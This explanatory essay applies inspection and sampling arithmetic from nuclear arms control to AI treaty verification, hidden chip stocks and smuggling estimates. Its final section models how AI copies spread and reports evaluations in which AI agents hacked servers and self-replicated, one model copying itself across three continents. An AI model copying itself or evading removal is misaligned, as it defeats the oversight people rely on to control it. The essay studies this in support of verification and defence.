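About 300 checks are enough to find a violation affecting 1% of items with 95% confidence, whether the stock contains 100,000 items or ten million. The number depends much more on the size of the violation. A violation affecting 10% of items takes only 29 checks to find with the same confidence, and one affecting 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the fraction of items affected.

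The Office of Technology Assessment applied this rule to surveillance flights over Soviet territory. It assumed that each flight had a 0.02% chance of spotting any given illegal missile, or about a 1% chance of spotting at least one if there were 50. Finding at least one of the 50 would take 229 flights for a 90% chance and 298 for a 95% chance. If the Soviets were hiding only five missiles, 229 flights would have about a 20% chance of finding any. Reaching 90% would take some 2,300 flights, so insisting on finding the smaller violation would require about ten times as many flights.

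The conclusions officials draw from such a search also depend on what they believed beforehand. In one of the office's examples, an analyst starts by assuming a 25% chance of no illegal missiles, a 70% chance of five and a 5% chance of 50. The table shows how 229 flights would change those estimates.

| Illegal missiles | Before the flights | After no sightings | After exactly one sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
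| 0 | 25% | 31% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 69% | 92% |
| 50 | 5% | 1% | 8% |

If the flights find nothing, the analyst can nearly rule out a significant violation but learns almost nothing about whether there is a small one. If they find one missile, there is certainly a violation, but probably a small one, because 50 missiles would usually have produced more sightings. A more suspicious analyst, who initially put the chance of 50 missiles at 30%, would still put it at 5% after a search that found nothing. People with different initial suspicions can therefore read the same inspection report and disagree about whether to trust the treaty.

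### The IAEA's thresholds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it has specified the amounts it needs to detect. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The current edition of its Safeguards Glossary, from 2022, sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more).

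These figures are much stricter than those for the superpowers. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Verification would have counted as adequate if inspectors could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. About a tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities, could therefore have gone unnoticed each year. That might have made little military difference to a country with thousands of warheads, though Brown warned that a president who called it adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. A country with no warheads, however, could become a nuclear power with one significant quantity.

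The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly to detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor, such as low-enriched uranium. The agency can allow longer in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

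The one-month goal does not always meet the timing condition. The agency estimates that plutonium metal could be turned into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, so a state that took some just after an inspection could have the components ready before the next one. The state would still have to assemble a working weapon, and cameras and seals might reveal the removal sooner, but other governments would have very little time to respond.

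The agency has used detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% as its high, medium and low levels when planning inspections. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. To steal 8 kilograms, a violator would have to empty four. Inspectors who choose containers at random, without repeats, would need to check 87 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 32 for a 50% chance, and 11 for a 20% chance.

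The violator could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 containers. Eleven checks would then have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 40, but the inspectors would notice the theft only if their instruments could detect that a tenth of a container's plutonium was missing. Inspectors therefore need many quick checks for empty containers and a smaller number of precise measurements.

A fixed threshold is harder to meet at larger facilities. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the operators can measure the total only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. To find a smaller loss, the agency has to measure more often or rely on other evidence, such as surveillance footage.

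The same arithmetic would apply to a register of AI chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 298, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This assumes the country could not bring a chip back, or copy its serial number, before the inspectors arrived.

### When the violator chooses where to hide

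The sampling rule assumes that the violator cannot predict where inspectors will look. If inspectors always visited the same half of a country's sites, a violator would use the other half, and no number of visits would detect the violation. Game theorists call such situations inspection games, in which each side chooses a strategy based on what the other is likely to do.

Suppose inspectors can visit only one of two sites. A violator could hide 60 missiles at the larger site or 20 at the smaller one, and inspectors would find them all if they visited the site it chose. If the inspectors always visit the larger site, the violator can safely hide 20 missiles at the smaller one. If they toss a coin, the violator does better to hide 60 at the larger site, where it can expect to keep 30 on average. The inspectors do best if they visit the larger site with 75% probability, because the violator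 can then expect to keep only 15 missiles whichever site it chooses (60 × 0.25 or 20 × 0.75). Inspectors should therefore concentrate on the places where a violation would matter most, but still visit the others sometimes.

The inspectors may not need a high chance of detection if the aim is deterrence. SIPRI asks whether a treaty needs a 90% chance of catching a violation, or whether 30% would be enough to put a violator off. Using Becker's approach, suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is above

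G ÷ (G + L)

A 30% chance is enough if the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%.

Inspectors also have to be willing to keep looking. If an inspection costs $1 million and catching a violation in time saves the inspecting side $20 million, inspections cost more than they save when violations occur in fewer than one case in 20. The inspectors would then be tempted to stop, and violations would become profitable again. In the simplest game-theory model of this situation, the two sides settle at a violation rate of 5%. A larger penalty does not reduce that rate, because the inspectors respond by inspecting less often. They can do better by committing in advance to inspect often enough to make cheating unprofitable, even when they expect to find nothing. An annual quota of inspections, such as the 18 that New START allowed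 each side, can serve as this commitment if the government uses all of it.

SIPRI considers such models "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because they depend on simplifying assumptions. Governments rarely know how much a rival would gain by cheating, and a violator may have more places to hide than a model includes. The SS-23s in Eastern Europe were outside the area that American inspectors could visit, so more inspections of Soviet missile bases would not have found them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities in states that choose to accept an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

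*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest systems of three kinds: IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF and START treaties, and the monitoring network for nuclear tests. That is a good record, but it leaves out any failures that nobody has discovered.

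## How much AI computing power could stay hidden

The IAEA can organise its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how many chips it takes to train a dangerous AI model, and the number falls as training methods improve. An AI treaty could still tolerate some hidden chips if inspectors would detect any stock large enough to matter, which is the condition Harold Brown applied to Soviet missiles.

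### Why proposals count chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and send abroad. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre takes up land and draws a lot of electricity, a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and officials can count the chips and the operations they perform.

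Very few companies make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, three firms produce the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the few factories that make them. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research institute Epoch AI.

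Phones and laptops would fall outside such a system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device can't contain one. Hundreds of consumer chips might match an H100's theoretical computing power, but slow connections and limited memory make them much less useful together.

Most proposals focus on training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the authorities would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

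### Two plans

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. He and his colleagues have drafted a treaty for this purpose, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

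The United States and China would lead the agreement. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the limit would be less than a hundredth of what the biggest developers already use. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

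The draft also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Like a ban on missiles outside declared bases, this rule makes violations easy to prove, because 17 H100s wired together in an undeclared building are a breach regardless of what they are computing.

Better algorithms could make models more capable without more compute, so the draft also restricts research. Monitored runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm in one would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspectors would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

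In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a different plan, called Plan A. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, outlines the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can audit the other. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.

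Neither plan depends on finding every chip. Under MIRI's halt, the danger from a hidden cluster depends mainly on its absolute size, because that determines whether it can train a dangerous model. Plan A lets the monitored data centres grow, so the hidden share of total computing power matters more. If a secret project had 500,000 H100-equivalents and the world had 200 million, it would have 0.25% of the total, and a tenfold increase in monitored compute would cut that to about 0.025%. The smaller share protects against the secret project overtaking everyone else, but it doesn't make a given model safer if the project loses control of it.

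### From chips to training time

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The length of a training run in seconds is therefore

total FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 4 × 10^14)

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
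| 16 | 5 years | about 500 years |

The bottom row shows why MIRI could leave clusters of 16 chips unmonitored. Each would need five years to break the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, although it could take just 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to start.

A secret cluster of 10,000 chips could break the ban in three days. Inspectors would be unlikely to catch such a short run in progress, so they would have to find the chips beforehand. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably be far less capable than those already in use, and a violation that small would do little harm. The treaty could therefore tolerate violations between 10^24 FLOP and the amount needed to train a dangerous model.

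If that amount were 10^26 FLOP, the tolerable number of hidden chips would depend on how quickly inspectors could find them. About 8,000 H100s could finish the run in a year, so a stock that could stay hidden that long would have to be smaller. If inspectors could find any stock within three months, they could tolerate about 32,000. The 10^26 figure is only an illustration. Developers have likely passed it already without causing a catastrophe, and the dangerous amount could be ten or a hundred times higher.

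The times in the table also assume that the chips work together efficiently on a single run that succeeds. If they were scattered over several sites and ran at only 20% of their peak speed, the run would take twice as long. A real project would also use some of its chips for experiments and might have to repeat a failed run.

### The enforcement breaking point

As the compute needed for a violation falls, some ways of enforcing a treaty stop working before others. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They express it in FLOP or an equivalent measure, such as the number of chips at a site.

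They apply this idea to inspectors' three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips enter the monitored system, and finding existing chips outside it. Monitoring a known chip does not become technically harder when the threshold falls, and in the worst case the operator can cut the power to the whole building. Following new chips from the factory also works at almost any threshold, at least until somebody can build an advanced chip factory in secret. Finding hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

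Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites whose owners make no effort to hide them become hard to detect below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. They cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for a government to examine them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use a similar amount of power.

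The figure of 10,000 relies heavily on one test, in which a program by Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and a program that finds half of small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

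A state that hid its chips deliberately could probably hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it likely that a state could hide 5,000-chip clusters, which use about 6 megawatts each, if it already had the chips. They therefore recommend tracking chips from production through any resale instead of looking for data centres.

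The more clusters a state hides, the more likely inspectors are to find at least one. If a state kept 100,000 chips at 20 sites, and each site independently had a 10% chance of being found in a year, the chance of inspectors finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. They would then know that a violation existed, though they might still have to find the remaining sites. Spreading the chips much more widely would involve more people who could report the violation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a network with tens of thousands of nodes and argues that its organisers could never be sure that no technician would report it.

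Inspectors can also combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, lists inspections, satellite and infrared images, data centre suppliers' records, and public sources such as news reports. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have an 87.5% chance. But the methods are only partly independent, because a small site has fewer employees and suppliers and also gives satellites a weaker signal, which makes all the methods less effective at once.

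MIRI's limit of 16 chips is far below any of these sizes. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison require licences for clusters above 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed. Governments could enforce all three limits on chips they already knew about, but they could not rely on satellites to find a cluster just over any of the limits.

### How many chips could escape

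Even if inspectors can't find a small site, they may be able to tell from sales records that chips are missing. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat a million as a rough upper bound on the size of a cluster that could be hidden today.

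The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts preparing one year before Plan A takes effect and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses a figure just above that range, with 98.5% of chips traced and 1.5% hidden. It adds that, by the project's calculation, a hidden effort of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

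One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the institute's own treaty. He offers no calculation and says nobody knows the true number.

The table converts these figures using a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the level at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long the whole hidden stock would take to reach 10^26 FLOP if it worked as a single cluster.

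| Source | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 20,000 to 280,000 | 0.1% to 1.4% | 5 months to 10 days |
| MIRI researcher | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% | 9.5 months to 6 days |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | up to about 1 million | up to 5% | 3 days at the upper bound |

The first two ranges are similar, and their width matters a lot in practice. With 10,000 hidden chips, inspectors would have most of a year to detect a 10^26 run, but with 500,000 they would have less than a week.

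The amount that could stay hidden also depends heavily on when an agreement starts. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The same shares of that total would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million, and the AI Futures Project's median estimate is 1.5 million. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller secret project, with about 500,000.

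A treaty can therefore cover a high percentage of AI compute and still miss a large amount. In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. A treaty that covered only those data centres would today miss about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. Plan A could still work with that gap, but a halt might fail.

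### Chip smuggling as a measured case

American export controls offer some evidence about how well governments keep track of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from a Washington research organisation, notes that officials have refused those licences by default. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents still reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute and comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

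One of Epoch AI's two methods for reaching this figure began with criminal cases and press investigations, which together alleged the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Since many smugglers are never caught, the researchers assumed a median detection rate of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found rates of 25% and 33%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million. The researchers then allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, which lowered the median to about 530,000.

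Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total, most of which remains unproven in court. In one, the US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived there. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China. If Megaspeed has an innocent explanation, the alleged total would fall by more than a third.

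Epoch AI's other method started from the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, whose annual sales ranged from a few hundred chips to thousands. The researchers multiplied the number of vendors by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that buyers imported directly. This gave a median estimate of 700,000. The two methods share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

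Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Trade statistics also suggest a large unrecorded flow. According to Epoch AI, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Some of the difference could come from how the two countries classify goods or record their origin.

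Public documents reveal only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, those shipments would have contained about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

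How much of this smuggling the United States can tolerate depends on what the controls are for. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine them. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's AI compute. It would be closer to a quarter of the 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts Western cloud services that Chinese customers use. Either way, the controls may still be working if the aim was to keep China well behind the United States in total compute. If the aim was to stop any Chinese developer from assembling 100,000 advanced chips, enough chips have probably got through for several developers to do so.

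The US government also changed the rule in January 2026, permitting capped sales to China of the H200, a chip with the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips if officials approved the licences, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Buyers with a legal supply have less reason to smuggle, so the noncompliance rate could fall while China's compute rose.

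Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. Some smuggled chips may be running in large, visible Chinese data centres. If China signed an agreement and opened its sites, inspectors could find those chips, and the number still hidden would be much smaller than 660,000. But the smugglers have mostly been private traders, and a government preparing to cheat could use its intelligence services and military sites. Barnett also warns that smuggled chips leave gaps in the sales records that inspectors would later need. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is slightly more than the AI Futures Project's percentages would allow for with today's stock.

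### Falling compute needs

All these comparisons become less favourable over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some level of performance, a secret project with a fixed number of chips could train a model that previously required twice as many.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compiles several estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it improves by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence range from 1.54 to 6.75. They based this on the falling price of running open-weights models that reach a given score on a test of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Their figure therefore covers the cost of running models, but a 2024 estimate found a similar pace for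 training. Across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is an improvement by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

The table applies the newer rate to the earlier example, in which inspectors find any hidden stock within three months and a dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. It shows the largest number of hidden H100-equivalents that could not finish such a run before inspectors found them.

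| Years from now | At 1.54 times a year | At 3.22 times a year | At 6.75 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 21,000 | 9,800 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 3,100 | 700 |
| 3 | 8,700 | 950 | 100 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 290 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 92 | 2 |

At the central rate, the tolerable amount falls below 10,000 within a year. At the slowest rate this takes between two and three years, and at the fastest about seven months. Below that level, satellites could no longer reliably find a site that mattered, even if its owner had made no effort to hide it. The table's assumption of a constant three-month detection time is also optimistic, since inspectors would probably take longer to find smaller stocks.

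If dangerous models needed 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26, all the numbers would be ten times higher, which would add about two years at the central rate. After a little over five years at that rate, 16 H100s could do the equivalent of today's 10^26 run in a year, so the clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would become dangerous. More efficient hardware also makes the search harder. If new chips needed a third of the power for the same work, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

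Much faster rates are possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the least compute used to reach a given capability has fallen, for several levels of capability. The weighted average of these estimates is 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The author chose the weights by judgement, which may explain part of the gap. The method also measures how little compute developers need to match results that others have already achieved, so the estimates may apply less to a secret project trying to go beyond them. At 60 times a year, the tolerable amount in the example would fall from 32,000 to about 530 in the first year.

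A single rate may also not fit projects of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with its own results for very small models. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. If the benefits of new algorithms depend on scale, small hidden clusters might gain less from them than large data centres. But 16 H100s can perform 10^16 operations in less than two seconds, so these models are much smaller than any that a secret project would want to train.

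The same paper attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older neural network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Progress that depends on a few large advances could leave the tolerable amount unchanged for years and then cut it suddenly, perhaps before a government had time to change the rules.

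Governments can try to slow progress in algorithms. MIRI's draft bans the research that produces it, and Plan A restricts new algorithms while letting monitored compute grow, because methods can leak to a secret project more easily than chips can. Limits on chips would only partly slow this progress. The MIRI researcher who guessed at the number of hidden chips cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent advances in algorithms took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Inspectors would have to detect such research through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on monitored runs.

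Hidden chips also wear out, and under a working treaty a cheater could not easily replace them, but this would help only if they wore out very quickly. If the amount a given set of chips can train grows 3.22 times a year, a secret project would have to lose 69% of its chips every year to stay equally capable. If it lost 10% a year, its capacity to train models would still almost triple each year. Astral Codex Ten treats the point at which academic hardware can train a dangerous model as one of the deadlines for Plan A, because after that a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible when anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

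## Whether removal can keep pace with copied AI systems

Unlike a hidden stock of chips, which stays about the same size, copies of an AI model can multiply while inspectors search for them. People can pass them on, or the model can install itself on other machines. Whether the authorities can tolerate a few copies depends on how fast they remove copies relative to how fast new ones appear.

### Growth and removal

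Suppose each copy produces new ones at an average rate of r a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d a day. Starting from a single copy, the expected number after t days is

e^((r − d) × t)

The copies spread if the rate at which they replicate, r, is greater than the rate at which they are removed, d, and die out if d is greater. Until somebody notices the copies, d is zero, so they keep spreading.

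| Doubling time | Copies after 10 unnoticed days | Copies after 30 unnoticed days | Average lifetime of a copy that would halt growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 32 | 32,768 | 2.9 days |
| 1 week | 3 | 20 | 10 days |
| 30 days | 1.3 | 2 | 43 days |

If copies of an AI system double every month, a defender who takes a month to notice them finds two, and can eliminate them by removing each within six weeks. If the copies double every two days, the same defender finds more than 32,000 and has to shut each down within three days on average just to stop the total from rising. Removing 99.9% of them at once would leave about 33, which could grow back to the original number in 20 days.

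A response team may also have a fixed capacity, like the regulator that could punish only five firms a year. If the team can remove 1,000 copies a day and the copies double every two days, it can stop their number from growing only while there are fewer than about 2,900. A single copy would multiply to that number in 23 days if none were removed. A team with ten times the capacity would have less than a week longer to act.

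Fast-spreading copies are less likely to go unnoticed for a month, though, because each new copy gives someone another chance to find one. If each copy has a 1% chance of being noticed each day, the average number of copies at the first discovery is about 36 when they double every two days and about three when they double monthly. If the daily chance is 0.01%, the average for copies that double every two days rises to about 3,500. Finding one copy also doesn't reveal where the others are.

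### The 1/R threshold

Defenders can slow the copying itself by protecting machines, much as vaccination slows a disease. Let R be the number of further copies that one copy would produce before its removal if every machine were unprotected. In the model above, R is r divided by d. If only a share s of machines is unprotected, each copy produces R × s others, and the spread stops when

s < 1/R

If a law required owners to secure their machines, s would be the noncompliance rate and 1/R would be the tolerance threshold. With an R of 5, the law could stop the spread even if almost 20% of owners ignored it, but with an R of 50, noncompliance would have to stay below 2%. Faster removal raises the threshold. For example, halving the time each copy survives would cut an R of 50 to 25 and raise the threshold to 4%.

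The rule assumes that every copy encounters protected and unprotected machines in the same proportions. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 servers are unprotected and R is 5. If the 1,000 are scattered evenly, each copy produces half a copy on average and the outbreak dies out. If all 1,000 belong to ten careless companies, and copies mostly attack machines on their own network, each copy produces about five others at first and the copies take over most of the 1,000. The noncompliance rate is 10% in both cases. Such clustering is likely, because machines with the same owner usually have the same software, budget and security staff.

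In 1967, 32 people in the Nigerian town of Abakaliki fell ill with smallpox. Most of the townspeople had received the vaccine, but one church refused it, and almost all of those who fell ill were members.

### How smallpox was contained

The smallpox campaign is also the best evidence that reactive suppression can eliminate something that spreads exponentially. When the World Health Organization intensified the campaign in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. The 1/R rule requires that share if each patient would infect five others, which is within the usual range of estimates for smallpox.

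In late 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria were short of smallpox vaccine, so they searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This method, called surveillance and containment, stopped transmission in the region within months, although not everyone had been vaccinated. The global campaign adopted it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

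Smallpox happened to be slow and conspicuous. An infected person usually became contagious only after about two weeks, when the fever and rash began. The rash showed who was ill, and the vaccine could still protect people a few days after exposure. A team that arrived soon after the first rash could therefore get ahead of the next round of infections, which satisfied the timing condition. The virus also had no animal hosts to survive in.

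The teams tried to respond to every case they found, so their enforcement was close to zero tolerance. The outbreaks they missed killed people but did not prevent later teams from completing the campaign. Copied AI systems would be harder to contain if they spread within hours, looked like ordinary software, or could do irreversible harm before anyone found them.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench divides self-copying into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did better at obtaining money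 and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world and had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted.

A model that succeeds at 60% of the separate tasks may still rarely complete the whole sequence. If it had to pass four stages, with a 60% chance of passing each, it would succeed about 13% of the time. It could raise that rate by retrying any stage it failed, unless the failure alerted somebody.

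In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several stages together by instructing AI agents to break into a weakly defended server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused.

| Model | Released | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
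| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Refusals affect the result most for GPT-5.4, which declined 46 of its 82 attempts. Its success rate falls to 15% if those count as failures. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of an open-weights model called Qwen. When Qwen models attempted the task themselves, the best of them succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In one demonstration, that model copied itself from machine to machine across three continents, making three new copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention after the first instruction.

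Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that the researchers cite. A copy that worked without interruption or failure for 10 days could produce 240 to 480 others. If R were that high, the 1/R rule would allow only 0.2% to 0.4% of machines to be unprotected.

That calculation assumes a suitable target is always available. The test servers had no active defences and one easy weakness each, and the researchers told the agents which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to find a vulnerable server with enough of the right chips. Air and colleagues consider this the most likely bottleneck but did not test it. If finding each target took a week, a copy would produce only about 1.4 others in 10 days, and the spread would stop once 30% of machines were protected. Until someone measures the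 search time, R could be anywhere between these values, or too low for the copies to spread.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative. It weighs two 2025 studies with contrasting results. In one, models copied themselves, though the researchers had given them access to the target machine. The other, the RepliBench paper, found that models fell short on some of the necessary skills. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating while it also had to acquire resources and evade detection. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, models also broke into the target machines and created a chain of copies, but they faced no live defenders and did not have to search for targets.

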